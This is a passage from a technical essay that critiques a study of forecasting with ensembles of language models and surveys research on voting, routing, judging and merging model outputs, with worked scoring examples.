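Aitchison and colleagues tested five models on 113 yes-or-no questions from a 2025 tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus, such as whether the chat company Discord would announce before July 2025 that it was planning to go public. Four were the off-the-shelf models Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Kimi K2.5. The fifth was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that Mantic had fine-tuned on other forecasting questions. A separate research stage gathered the information available at the time, and each model then forecast each question three times.

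The score was the Metaculus baseline score, which is log loss turned upside down and rescaled. If a forecast gives probability p to what actually happens, it earns

100 × (1 + log₂ p) = 100 − 144 × log loss

A forecast of 50% earns 0 and certainty in the right answer earns 100. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of an 80% forecast, which earns 68 if the event happens and −132 if it doesn't. An earlier account of the same experiments, Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* (March 2026), reports that forecasting 18.8% every time, the share of such questions that resolved "yes" in the previous tournament, would earn 22.3 on this test. It reports that the fine-tuned model earned 45.8, marginally more than the best off-the-shelf model.

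Aitchison and colleagues then gave each team five forecasts per question, with at most three from any one model, and scored all 101 ways to divide them among the models. They also measured each model's "replaceability", the number of points lost by switching from the best team to the best team that excludes that model.

| Model | Forecasts in the best team | Points lost without it |
|---|---|---|
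| Grok 4 | 1 | About 1.7 |
| Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b | 2 | About 0.6 |
| GPT-5 | 1 | Under 0.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | Under 0.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0 | 0 by definition |

They also tried mixing three models with any weights. Mixing GPT-5 with Gemini 3 Pro gained at most 0.6 points over the better of the two. Adding the fine-tuned model gained about 2.7 points, with best weights of 56% for the fine-tuned model, 26% for Gemini 3 Pro and 18% for GPT-5. When Grok 4 replaced GPT-5, the best weights were 48% for the fine-tuned model and 26% for each of the others.

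### The argument

Aitchison and colleagues explain these results with the ensemble identity. Their reasoning runs as follows:

1. The error of an averaging ensemble is the average error of its members minus their diversity, and Wood and colleagues extended this to the log score.
2. The five models score within a few points of each other on their own, so diversity is what distinguishes one addition to a team from another.
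3. Grok 4's forecasts differ more from those of the other off-the-shelf models, and removing it costs the most, although it ranks only third on its own.
4. A fixed budget of forecasts is therefore better spent on accurate models that differ than on repeated forecasts from the strongest one.

### Averaging probabilities under a log score

The paper's appendix gives Krogh and Vedelsby's equation for squared error, where the matching combination rule is the mean. It then concludes, citing Wood and colleagues, that under any Bregman loss an ensemble improves on its average member "exactly to the extent that members disagree". For log loss, this is true of the product rule, which averages log-odds. Aitchison and colleagues averaged the probabilities instead, so their gain depends on the actual outcome as well as on how much the models disagreed.

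If four of a team's five forecasts give an event a 10% chance and the fifth gives it 30%, the mean forecast is 14%. Its log loss is lower than the members' average log loss by 0.7 hundredths of a bit if the event doesn't happen and by 16.8 hundredths if it does. Averaging the log-odds instead would reduce the loss by 2.8 hundredths of a bit whether or not the event happens.

The paper's own measure of disagreement, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, has a similar problem because it doesn't depend on the outcome. It is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from each of two forecasts to their mean. For the earlier forecasts, 0.70 and 0.97, it is 0.075, while the gain from averaging them is 0.013 or 0.553, depending on the outcome.

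The averaged probability still never scores below the average member, because log loss is convex. But Aitchison and colleagues then clipped the average to between 5% and 95%, and the clipped average can score below the average member. If all five forecasts are 99% and the event happens, the average member scores 98.6 and the clipped average scores 92.6. If the event doesn't happen, clipping raises the score from −564 to −332, so it improves the score on average if such confident forecasts fail more than about 2.5% of the time. According to the paper, leaving out the clipping changes the scores by a small constant and doesn't affect the pattern.

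### Replaceability and diversity

The appendix calls replaceability the "empirical counterpart" of a model's contribution to diversity. But replaceability is a difference between two teams' scores, so it also includes any change in their members' average accuracy. The table separates the two effects for the example above, in which a forecast of 30% replaces one of five forecasts of 10%.

| Change in points | Event doesn't happen | Event happens |
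|---|---|---|
| Average member's score | −7.3 | +31.7 |
| Gain from averaging | +0.7 | +16.8 |
| Team's score | −6.6 | +48.5 |

Most of the change comes from the members' own accuracy, which can raise or lower the team's score. If events like this happen 18.8% of the time, the dissenting forecast adds 3.8 points on average. Almost all of that gain comes from averaging, because the accuracy effects nearly cancel. If such events happen 10% of the time, the same forecast lowers the team's score by about 1 point on average, even though the team is equally diverse.

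Replacing one language model with another can also change bias and variance, which is the case the July 2026 review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* warns about.

Grok 4's 1.7 points probably come mostly from disagreement. It has a fifth of the weight in the best team, so replacing it with a model that scores three points lower on its own would reduce the average member's score by only 0.6. This isn't certain, because the best team without Grok 4 may also divide the other four forecasts differently. Aitchison and colleagues could have settled this by reporting the average member's score for both teams.

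The scores of under 0.1 for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro mean that the remaining models can make up for the loss of either one, not that the ensemble could do without both. If two models always gave identical forecasts, removing either one would do no harm, even if removing both would do a lot.

### Choosing and scoring on the same questions

Aitchison and colleagues used the same 113 questions to pick the best of the 101 teams and to report its score. That score is therefore probably partly luck, and so are the gains from the best weights in the three-model mixes.

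This also affects replaceability. Of the 101 teams, 40 leave out Grok 4. The best of all 101 can't score lower than the best of those 40, so replaceability is never negative, and a model that helped only by luck would still appear to contribute.

The paper gives no confidence intervals. It describes the ranking of the models as robust and the sizes of their contributions as indicative, but the ranking comes from the same noisy differences. If every question were like the example with one dissenting forecast, and 18.8% resolved "yes", the standard error of the difference between the two teams would be about 2.0 points over 113 questions, which is more than the 1.7 points credited to Grok 4. The actual standard error depends on how often and how widely the models disagreed. A bootstrap would estimate it by redrawing the questions at random many times and repeating the whole search for the best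 team each time.

Metaculus used a better design in a spring 2026 tournament, though the results were still noisy. It chose its team of forecasting bots on one set of questions, then compared the team with professional human forecasters on 99 others. The bot team scored 1.25 points below the professionals, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.87 below to 2.37 above. The interval should be narrower when comparing two teams of language models that share most of their members, because their scores would differ less from question to question. On the same 99 questions, the top bot alone scored 4.51 points below the professionals, and teams of two to ten bots scored about 2 below. Metaculus considered the results too noisy to recommend one team size in that range over another, although teams of 30 or more did clearly worse.

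According to Thinking Machines, the fine-tuned model was trained on roughly 10,000 questions covering August 2024 to December 2025, a period that includes the months when the test questions resolved. The training and test sets have no questions in common, but a training question about one event could still reveal something about a related event in the test. This could make the fine-tuned model look more accurate and more distinctive than it would be on future events, though it wouldn't explain the result for Grok 4.

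### The team that the search left out

Aitchison and colleagues set out to show that it is wrong to draw every forecast from the strongest model. But they allow at most three forecasts per model, which excludes all five teams that draw every forecast from one model and the 20 teams that draw four from one model. This limit therefore guarantees their finding that the best team never relies on a single model.

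Averaging repeated forecasts from one model can help a good deal. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) averaged ten runs of GPT-5.1 with web search and reduced the Brier score by 6.6%, from 0.152 to 0.142. By the formula for members that differ only by chance, five runs should give eight ninths of that improvement, a reduction of about 5.8%.

It is also unclear how many forecasts each team used. The paper's formula multiplies each model's weight by the average of its three runs. If the code follows the formula, the best team of five forecasts uses 12, and a single model uses three. Part of the 2.7 points gained by the three-model mix could then come from using nine runs instead of three. That part is probably small, since mixing GPT-5 with Gemini 3 Pro doubled the number of runs and gained at most 0.6 points.

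### What survives

Averaging the models' probabilities, before clipping, does give a score at least as good as the average member's, as the paper claims. The evidence that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro make similar forecasts is fairly direct, because the paper measures this without using the outcomes. On these 113 questions, mixing models that made different forecasts scored better than mixing models that made similar ones. The models' solo scores were close, so a modest gain from averaging could let a team beat its best member.

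Grok 4 may be the most valuable addition on new questions, but that is still a hypothesis, and the 1.7 points are not an estimate of its future contribution. Mixing models instead of running the best one five times is plausible advice, but the search didn't test it directly.

Results from other sets of models show that an ensemble's benefit depends heavily on which models are available. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), seven models' forecasts of football matches had an average correlation of 0.943. Individual models had Brier scores between 0.506 and 0.546, and the ensemble's score was only 0.0047 better than the average member's. None of the seven comparisons between the ensemble and a single model was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. In *ForecastGym* (2026), the mean of four models had a final Brier score of 0.219, against 0.217 for the best single model. The market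 price scored 0.176, and mixing in the models' forecasts didn't improve that score. Finding a better source may therefore improve a forecast more than adding another language model.

### Averaging weights instead of predictions

Some researchers apply the same theory to merged models, which they make by averaging the weights (the numbers learned in training) of several networks. A merged model takes less compute to run than an ensemble because it is a single network. But it doesn't combine its members' outputs, so neither the identity nor the guarantee that an ensemble does at least as well as its average member applies to it directly.

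Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, worked out when the theory applies approximately. Close to the averaged weights, each member's output is roughly the merged model's output plus a term proportional to how far the member's weights are from the average. These distances cancel when one averages over the members, just as deviations from the mean cancel in the proof for squared error. The remaining difference between the merged model and the ensemble grows with the square of the distance. For M members that differ only by chance, the expected squared error of the merged model is therefore

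bias + variance/M + (1 − 1/M) × covariance + a term of order Δ²

where Δ is the largest distance between a member's weights and the average. The first three terms are those of an ordinary ensemble.

A model with a single weight w and output w² shows why the last term matters. Members with weights of 0.9 and 1.1 have outputs of 0.81 and 1.21, which average 1.01, close to the merged model's output of 1.00. Members with weights of −1 and 1 both output 1, but their merged weight is 0, so the merged model outputs 0. If the correct output is 1, the merged model is off by 1 even though both members are exactly right.

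Something similar happens in large networks. Kim and colleagues averaged the weights of language models they had trained separately from scratch, and the merged model scored near chance on standard benchmarks. Merging works mainly when the members start from the same pretrained model. Ramé and colleagues did this and varied the training settings only mildly. They point out that the members' predictions should differ while their weights stay close together, and that these two requirements conflict.

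Later papers can misquote the formula. *The Mean is the Mirage* (2026), a paper on merging models for medical images, attributes to Ramé and colleagues a version with a minus sign before the covariance and no division by M. For identical models the covariance equals the variance, so the two terms would cancel in this version, which wrongly implies that copying a model removes its variance. In the original formula the two terms add up to the variance of a single model, so copying doesn't reduce the variance.

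Rojas and Alvarez-Melis also cite the decomposition of Wood and colleagues to motivate their study of merged models, although they note that the approximation gets worse as the models' weights move apart. They measure diversity as the number of errors that only one of two models makes, divided by the number that both make. This measure requires the correct labels, so it isn't the diversity in the theorem, which doesn't require them.

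Even when merging is safe, the benefit can be too small to detect. *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026) merged copies of a model trained with the same recipe but different random seeds. Merging two copies improved accuracy by 0.4 percentage points over the members' average, with an interval from −0.2 to 0.9, and merging four improved it by 0.3, with an interval from −0.6 to 1.3. The paper concludes that merging did no harm but didn't measurably help.

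### A procedure for checking such arguments

The following steps apply to any claim that an ensemble reduces risk because its members are diverse:

1. Identify the loss that scores the final predictions. For error rates there is no exact identity, and a majority vote can do worse than its average member.
2. Identify the combining rule, including anything done after averaging, such as clipping. If the rule matches the loss, check on a few cases that the average member loss minus the diversity equals the ensemble's loss. If it doesn't match, the most that convexity can guarantee is that the mean prediction does no worse than the average member.
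3. Identify the baseline. The theorem concerns the average member, so a claim to beat the best member, repeated runs of one model or a larger model needs its own test at equal cost.
4. Find out what else changed when diversity rose. Comparing the average member loss of the two ensembles shows how much of the improvement came from more accurate members.
5. Find out which data the researchers used to choose the members and weights. If the reported score comes from the same data, choose the ensemble again on half of the cases and score it on the other half.

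## Language models that vote on or merge answers

Under log loss, the average of several models' probability forecasts never scores worse than the models do on average. But people usually want an answer from a language model, such as an option letter, a number, a program or a few sentences. These answers can't be averaged in the same way, so a system with several models has to select one answer or have another model write a new one.

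Selection takes several forms. A vote returns the most common answer. A router chooses which model will answer, usually from the wording of the question. A cascade runs a cheap model first and calls a stronger one if the cheap model's confidence seems low. A judge is another language model that picks one of the answers. In merging, another model reads the answers and writes its own, which may match none of them.

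### How much of the guarantee remains

Answers that are either right or wrong fall under the 0/1 loss, so the earlier results for majority votes apply. A majority vote's error is at most twice the members' average error, and no higher than that average if the ensemble is competent. Without an answer key, a developer can't tell good diversity from bad.

Every selection method returns one of the members' answers, so if all the members agree, the system returns their shared answer. If they are all right, the system is right too.

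When a language model merges the members' answers, the ensemble can do worse than every member. If three models all correctly answer 12 and the merging model writes 13, the average member's error is 0 and the ensemble's is 1. The merging model may also solve a problem that all three got wrong. Its output isn't a fixed function of the members' answers, because it also depends on their order, the wording of the prompt and the merging model's training. One can still subtract the merged system's error from the average member's, but the theory doesn't limit how negative the difference can be.

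### When every member is wrong

A selection method cannot be right on a question that every member gets wrong. If β is the share of such questions, the method's accuracy is at most 1 − β. A perfect selector would reach this limit, so the most any selector can gain over the best member is that member's error rate minus β.

The ceiling is a poor guide to a vote's accuracy. In the earlier example with three voters and six questions, case A has no question that all three get wrong, so its ceiling is 100%, but the vote is right on only half the questions. In case B, all three get one question wrong, so the ceiling is 5/6, and the vote reaches it. Every pairwise statistic is the same in both cases, so β can't be computed from them.

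Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, credits the ceiling to Kuncheva's work on classifiers and measures it for current language models. The full pool had 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A program checked the models' answers to competition maths problems and multiple-choice science questions, and ran their code for programming contest problems against stored tests.

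| | Maths | Code | Science, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 67 | 18 | 52 |
| Questions | 330 | 63 | 130 |
| Every model wrong | 5.2% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Ceiling | 94.8% | 92.1% | 100% |
| Best single model | 83.6% | 82.5% | 84.6% |
| Largest possible gain | 11.2 points | 9.6 points | 15.4 points |

The figures for β rest on few questions, 17 in maths and 5 in code. The 95% interval for maths runs from 3.0% to 8.1%. Chen uses the lower end for a test that a developer can run before building anything. With 97.5% confidence, no selector using these models could score above 97.0% on problems of this kind, so it could gain at most 13.4 points over a model that scores 83.6%. If that gain wouldn't justify the cost of running the extra models, the developer can stop there. The test needs no new model calls, but someone has to grade the answers.

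The science result depends on the question format. Chen put the same questions to 18 models without the answer options, and a panel of five language models graded the replies. All 18 models were wrong on 10 of the 79 questions with complete results, or 12.7%. With the options, they were never all wrong on the same question. The size of the effect depends on the grading. All 18 models failed 3 questions if one judge was enough to pass an answer, and 19 if all five judges had to pass it.

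Guessing probably explains much of the difference. If 18 models picked at random among four options, they would all be wrong on only 0.6% of questions. A perfect selector would get credit for the lucky guesses, but no real selector could recognise them. For the same reason, adding even a useless model to the pool never lowers the ceiling.

Developers often judge a pool by the average correlation between pairs of models' errors. Chen took the hidden-score model described earlier, in which a voter errs when a normally distributed score falls below a threshold, and fitted it to the error correlations on the maths problems. The fitted model predicted that all 67 language models would fail together on 2.1% of the problems, but the observed rate was 2.5 times that. The predicted and observed rates matched for pools of two models, and the gap widened as the pool grew.

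A simple model reproduces this pattern. Suppose every model fails on the same 5% of questions, and each independently gets 20% of the others wrong. Two models then both fail on 8.8% of questions, and ten models all fail on 5.0%, which adding more models would not reduce. The hidden-score model can match the figure for two models, but its predicted rate of shared failure falls towards zero as more models are added. To find β, a developer should therefore count the questions that every model gets wrong.

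### How much of the gap selectors close

Chen tested four routers on a pool of 15 models and a mix of fairly easy questions. The best single model answered 92.3% correctly, and a perfect selector would have reached 96.7%. The best router closed about 9% of this gap, with an interval that included zero, and one trained router did clearly worse than always using the best model. GPT-5-mini, given a description of each model's strengths, sent every question to the best model. The prompt seems to contain little information about which model will be right when the strong models disagree.

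Across all 455 possible groups of three from the 15 models, the majority vote scored lower on average than the group's best member. The gap was 2 points on the easy mix and 10 points on MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice test. In most of these groups, two weaker models could outvote a strong one.

Chen also compared groups of equally good models with repeated samples from the best one, a comparison that the forecasting paper's search excluded. The errors of six models with accuracies between 74% and 86.5% had an average correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.80 for repeated samples from one model. With three answers from each, the mixed group scored 2.7 points higher on average and was ahead in all 60 random splits of the data. On the maths problems, where the errors were more alike, the advantage was 2.0 points and could have been due to chance. Mixing models can therefore beat sampling one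 model repeatedly when the models are well matched, but the evidence comes mainly from one group of six.

*Mo' Models, Mo' Problems* (Marjanović, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight ways of choosing members for routers, votes and judges on hard science questions. Enlarging the pool often lowered the system's accuracy below that of its best model. Choosing all candidates from one model family gave the best results relative to a single model, although one would expect such models to make similar mistakes.

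### Shared wrong answers

The result of a plurality vote depends on which wrong answers the members give. Suppose two of five models are right. If the other three give three different wrong answers, the right answer wins with two votes to one for each wrong answer. If all three give the same wrong answer, the right answer loses by three votes to two.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions to measure how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong.

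| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Two models were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they came from the same company, had the same architecture or were similar in size. More accurate models also agreed more, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for these factors. On Helm, an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy went with about 5 points more agreement, compared with 2 points for sharing a company. On HuggingFace, where the models varied much more, company and architecture mattered more. Some pairs agreed for no published reason. For example, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

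Models can easily agree on wrong answers more often than random choice would predict, because a well-written question has a tempting wrong option that would attract even unrelated models. Wrong answer keys could also explain part of the link between accuracy and shared errors, since two accurate models that both gave the true answer would be counted as sharing an error. Neither effect matters much to someone running a vote, because matching wrong answers count against the right one whatever the cause.

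Shared errors also affect models used as judges. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for grading the others. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked wrong answers correct when they matched its own. It often overrated models from its own company most. A judge that picks among candidate answers probably has the same weakness.

To estimate which models will fail together before collecting graded answers, Tieman and Markou compared what their 38 models wrote in reply to 100 open-ended prompts. Their measure relies on file compression. If two replies have similar structure, a compressor can store them together in little more space than one of them. Writing C(x) for the compressed size of reply x and xy for the two replies joined, the distance is

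(C(xy) − the smaller of C(x) and C(y)) / the larger of C(x) and C(y)

Two replies that compress to 400 bytes each and 640 bytes together have a distance of 240/400 = 0.6. Length and choice of characters also affect the distance, so Tieman and Markou shuffled the bytes of each reply, computed the distance again, and kept only the part of the original distance that the shuffled distance didn't predict.

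Pairs of models that were further apart on this compression measure gave the same wrong answer less often on all ten benchmarks. The relationship was weak. With ability and similarity of meaning held fixed, the rank correlation averaged −0.22, which accounts for about 5% of the remaining variation, and it weakened to between −0.11 and −0.13 when meaning was measured with stronger models. Differences in meaning did not predict fewer shared errors once the compression measure was held fixed.

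Tieman and Markou used this measure to choose the diverse groups of five described earlier. Those groups gave wrong majority answers to 11.4 per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for groups of matched ability. When Tieman and Markou required four of the five to agree, the diverse groups answered fewer questions and were no more reliable on those they answered. The measure needs no labels. It helps to predict an ensemble's gain but, unlike diversity under squared error, does not equal that gain.

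### Diversity measures and ability

Most older diversity measures use the answer key but have a different weakness. If two models each get 10% of questions wrong, and never the same ones, exactly one of them is right on 20% of questions. If two models each get 40% wrong, and are both wrong on 25%, exactly one of them is right on 30%. The second pair therefore counts as more diverse, even though the first pair never fails together.

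*Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (Donghwan Kim, 2026) compared the majority vote of three language models with the best of the three. It tested every possible group of three from 30 models on MMLU-Pro, 22 on TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and 20 on MuSiQue (questions that need facts from several paragraphs).

| | MMLU-Pro | TruthfulQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
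| Groups of three | 4,060 | 1,540 | 1,140 |
| Vote beat the best member | 9.95% | 4.68% | 0.61% |
| Average gain over the best member | −3.7 points | −2.7 points | −7.1 points |
| Vote beat the best member, chosen on other questions | 16.2% | 12.8% | 3.4% |

In every group, some member was right on a question that the best member got wrong, so a perfect selector would have beaten the best member. The vote usually didn't, because the two weaker members overruled the best member's correct answers about three to four times as often as they corrected its wrong ones. These percentages cover all possible groups, including many that put a strong model with two much weaker ones. Voting should help more often when the three models have similar ability.

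Without any adjustment, groups whose members disagreed more gained less from voting, with rank correlations between −0.59 and −0.69. This is mostly because weaker models disagree more and also make worse voters. When Kim held the best member's accuracy and the average accuracy fixed, the correlation between disagreement and gain became positive on MMLU-Pro (0.29) and TruthfulQA (0.25) but stayed slightly negative on MuSiQue (−0.13). The double-fault measure, which counts shared errors, correlated negatively with the gain on all three tests, though the interval for MuSiQue included zero.

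That negative correlation is partly arithmetic. Let D be the average share of questions on which a pair of members are both wrong, and F the share on which all three are. A question that exactly two members get wrong counts for one of the three pairs, and a question that all three get wrong counts for every pair. So 3D is the share with exactly two wrong plus 3F. The vote is wrong in both situations, which gives

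vote error = 3D − 2F

D is 1/6 in both case A and case B. F is 0 in case A, so the vote's error is 1/2, and F is 1/6 in case B, so the vote's error is 1/6. For a fixed D, the vote does better when more of the shared errors fall on questions that all three models get wrong, although such questions also lower the highest accuracy that selection can reach.

When Kim held all three members' accuracies fixed, the double-fault correlations shrank to −0.28, −0.20 and −0.07. On held-out questions, none of the audit's five measures materially improved on a prediction from the three accuracies alone.

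Ali (2026), in *Quantifying Diversity of Thought*, finds that a diversity measure predicts the gain from voting better when it accounts for the models' accuracy. The gain is the number of wrong answers the vote corrects minus the number of right answers it overturns. The plain correlation between two models' successes explained at most 9% of the variation in gains, while a version adjusted for accuracy explained 67% on the science benchmark SuperGPQA. Ali also used that benchmark to fit a formula combining the adjusted correlation with the models' accuracies. Without refitting, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the actual gains on a set of forensic tasks, but only 0.51 on the smaller science set GPQA Diamond. Such a formula still needs graded answers, and a developer who has those can usually score the vote directly.

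### When another model writes the answer

For a merged answer, even the meaning of "gain" is unclear, because a merging model can answer the question without any help. Donghwan Kim (2026), in *Where Do LLM Ensemble Gains Come From?*, separates the possibilities by giving one merging model, GPT-5.6 Luna, the same questions under four conditions:

- no candidate answers
- one candidate answer, with the other slots marked as empty
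- one candidate answer repeated in every slot
- a different candidate answer in each slot

Kim used pairs of models as the sources of candidates on 100 questions from MultiHopRAG, which require facts from several news articles. Two different candidates scored 9.3 points higher than one candidate repeated, 1.0 point higher than a single candidate and 3.0 points lower than no candidates. Only the 9.3-point difference is clearly more than chance. Most of it arises because Luna scored 8.3 points lower when a candidate was repeated than when it was shown once, so reporting only the first comparison would make the harm from repetition look like a benefit of diversity.

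Repetition isn't always harmful. Kim tested a weaker and a stronger set of models, with three candidates, on 200 FRAMES questions, which also combine several facts.

| What Luna saw | Weaker candidates | Stronger candidates |
|---|---|---|
| No candidates | 46.5% | 46.5% |
| One candidate | 45.2% | 55.3% |
| One candidate, three times | 38.8% | 58.7% |
| Three different candidates | 41.5% | 62.0% |

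With the weaker set, Luna did best without using the other models' answers. With the stronger set, three candidates raised its accuracy by 15.5 points. Repeating a candidate lowered accuracy by 6.3 points in the weaker set and raised it by 3.3 points in the stronger one. An exploratory breakdown suggests this is because repetition tended to help when the candidate was right and hurt when it was wrong, as if each copy were further evidence for the answer. The stronger models also had far more room to reason before answering, so the improvement comes from extra computing as well as better models.

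A merging model can also lose information. In another experiment, three copies of one model each read a different share of the documents relevant to a question, and Luna then answered from their answers, from all the documents, or from both. On FRAMES, it scored 47.2% from the answers, 65.6% from the documents and 65.7% from both. On MultiHopRAG, it scored 74.7% from the answers, 91.0% from the documents and 80.7% from both, so adding the answers to the documents lowered its score by about 10 points. No selection method or average behaves like this, because neither produces an answer of its own that the candidates' answers could replace.

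The right baseline depends on the decision, so the next table compares the stronger FRAMES system, at 62.0%, with five baselines. The figures for candidates working alone come from an earlier run in which Luna alone scored 2 points lower, so they are only roughly comparable.

| Rival | Accuracy | Gain from merging |
|---|---|---|
| Luna alone | 46.5% | 15.5 points |
| Average candidate alone | 54.5% | 7.5 points |
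| Luna with one candidate | 55.3% | 6.7 points |
| Luna with one candidate, three times | 58.7% | 3.3 points |
| Best candidate alone (Gemini 3.8 Flash) | 61.5% | 0.5 points |

A team that already uses Luna can judge from the comparison with Luna alone whether outside help is worthwhile. The comparisons with one candidate, shown once or repeated, test whether several different candidates help more than one. The ensemble identity uses the average candidate as its baseline, and merging gave a respectable gain over it. But a team that is free to choose any system should compare the merged answer with the best candidate, and merging gained almost nothing over that candidate while adding three more model calls per question. Kim did not test using those calls to ask Gemini 3.8 Flash four times and take a vote.
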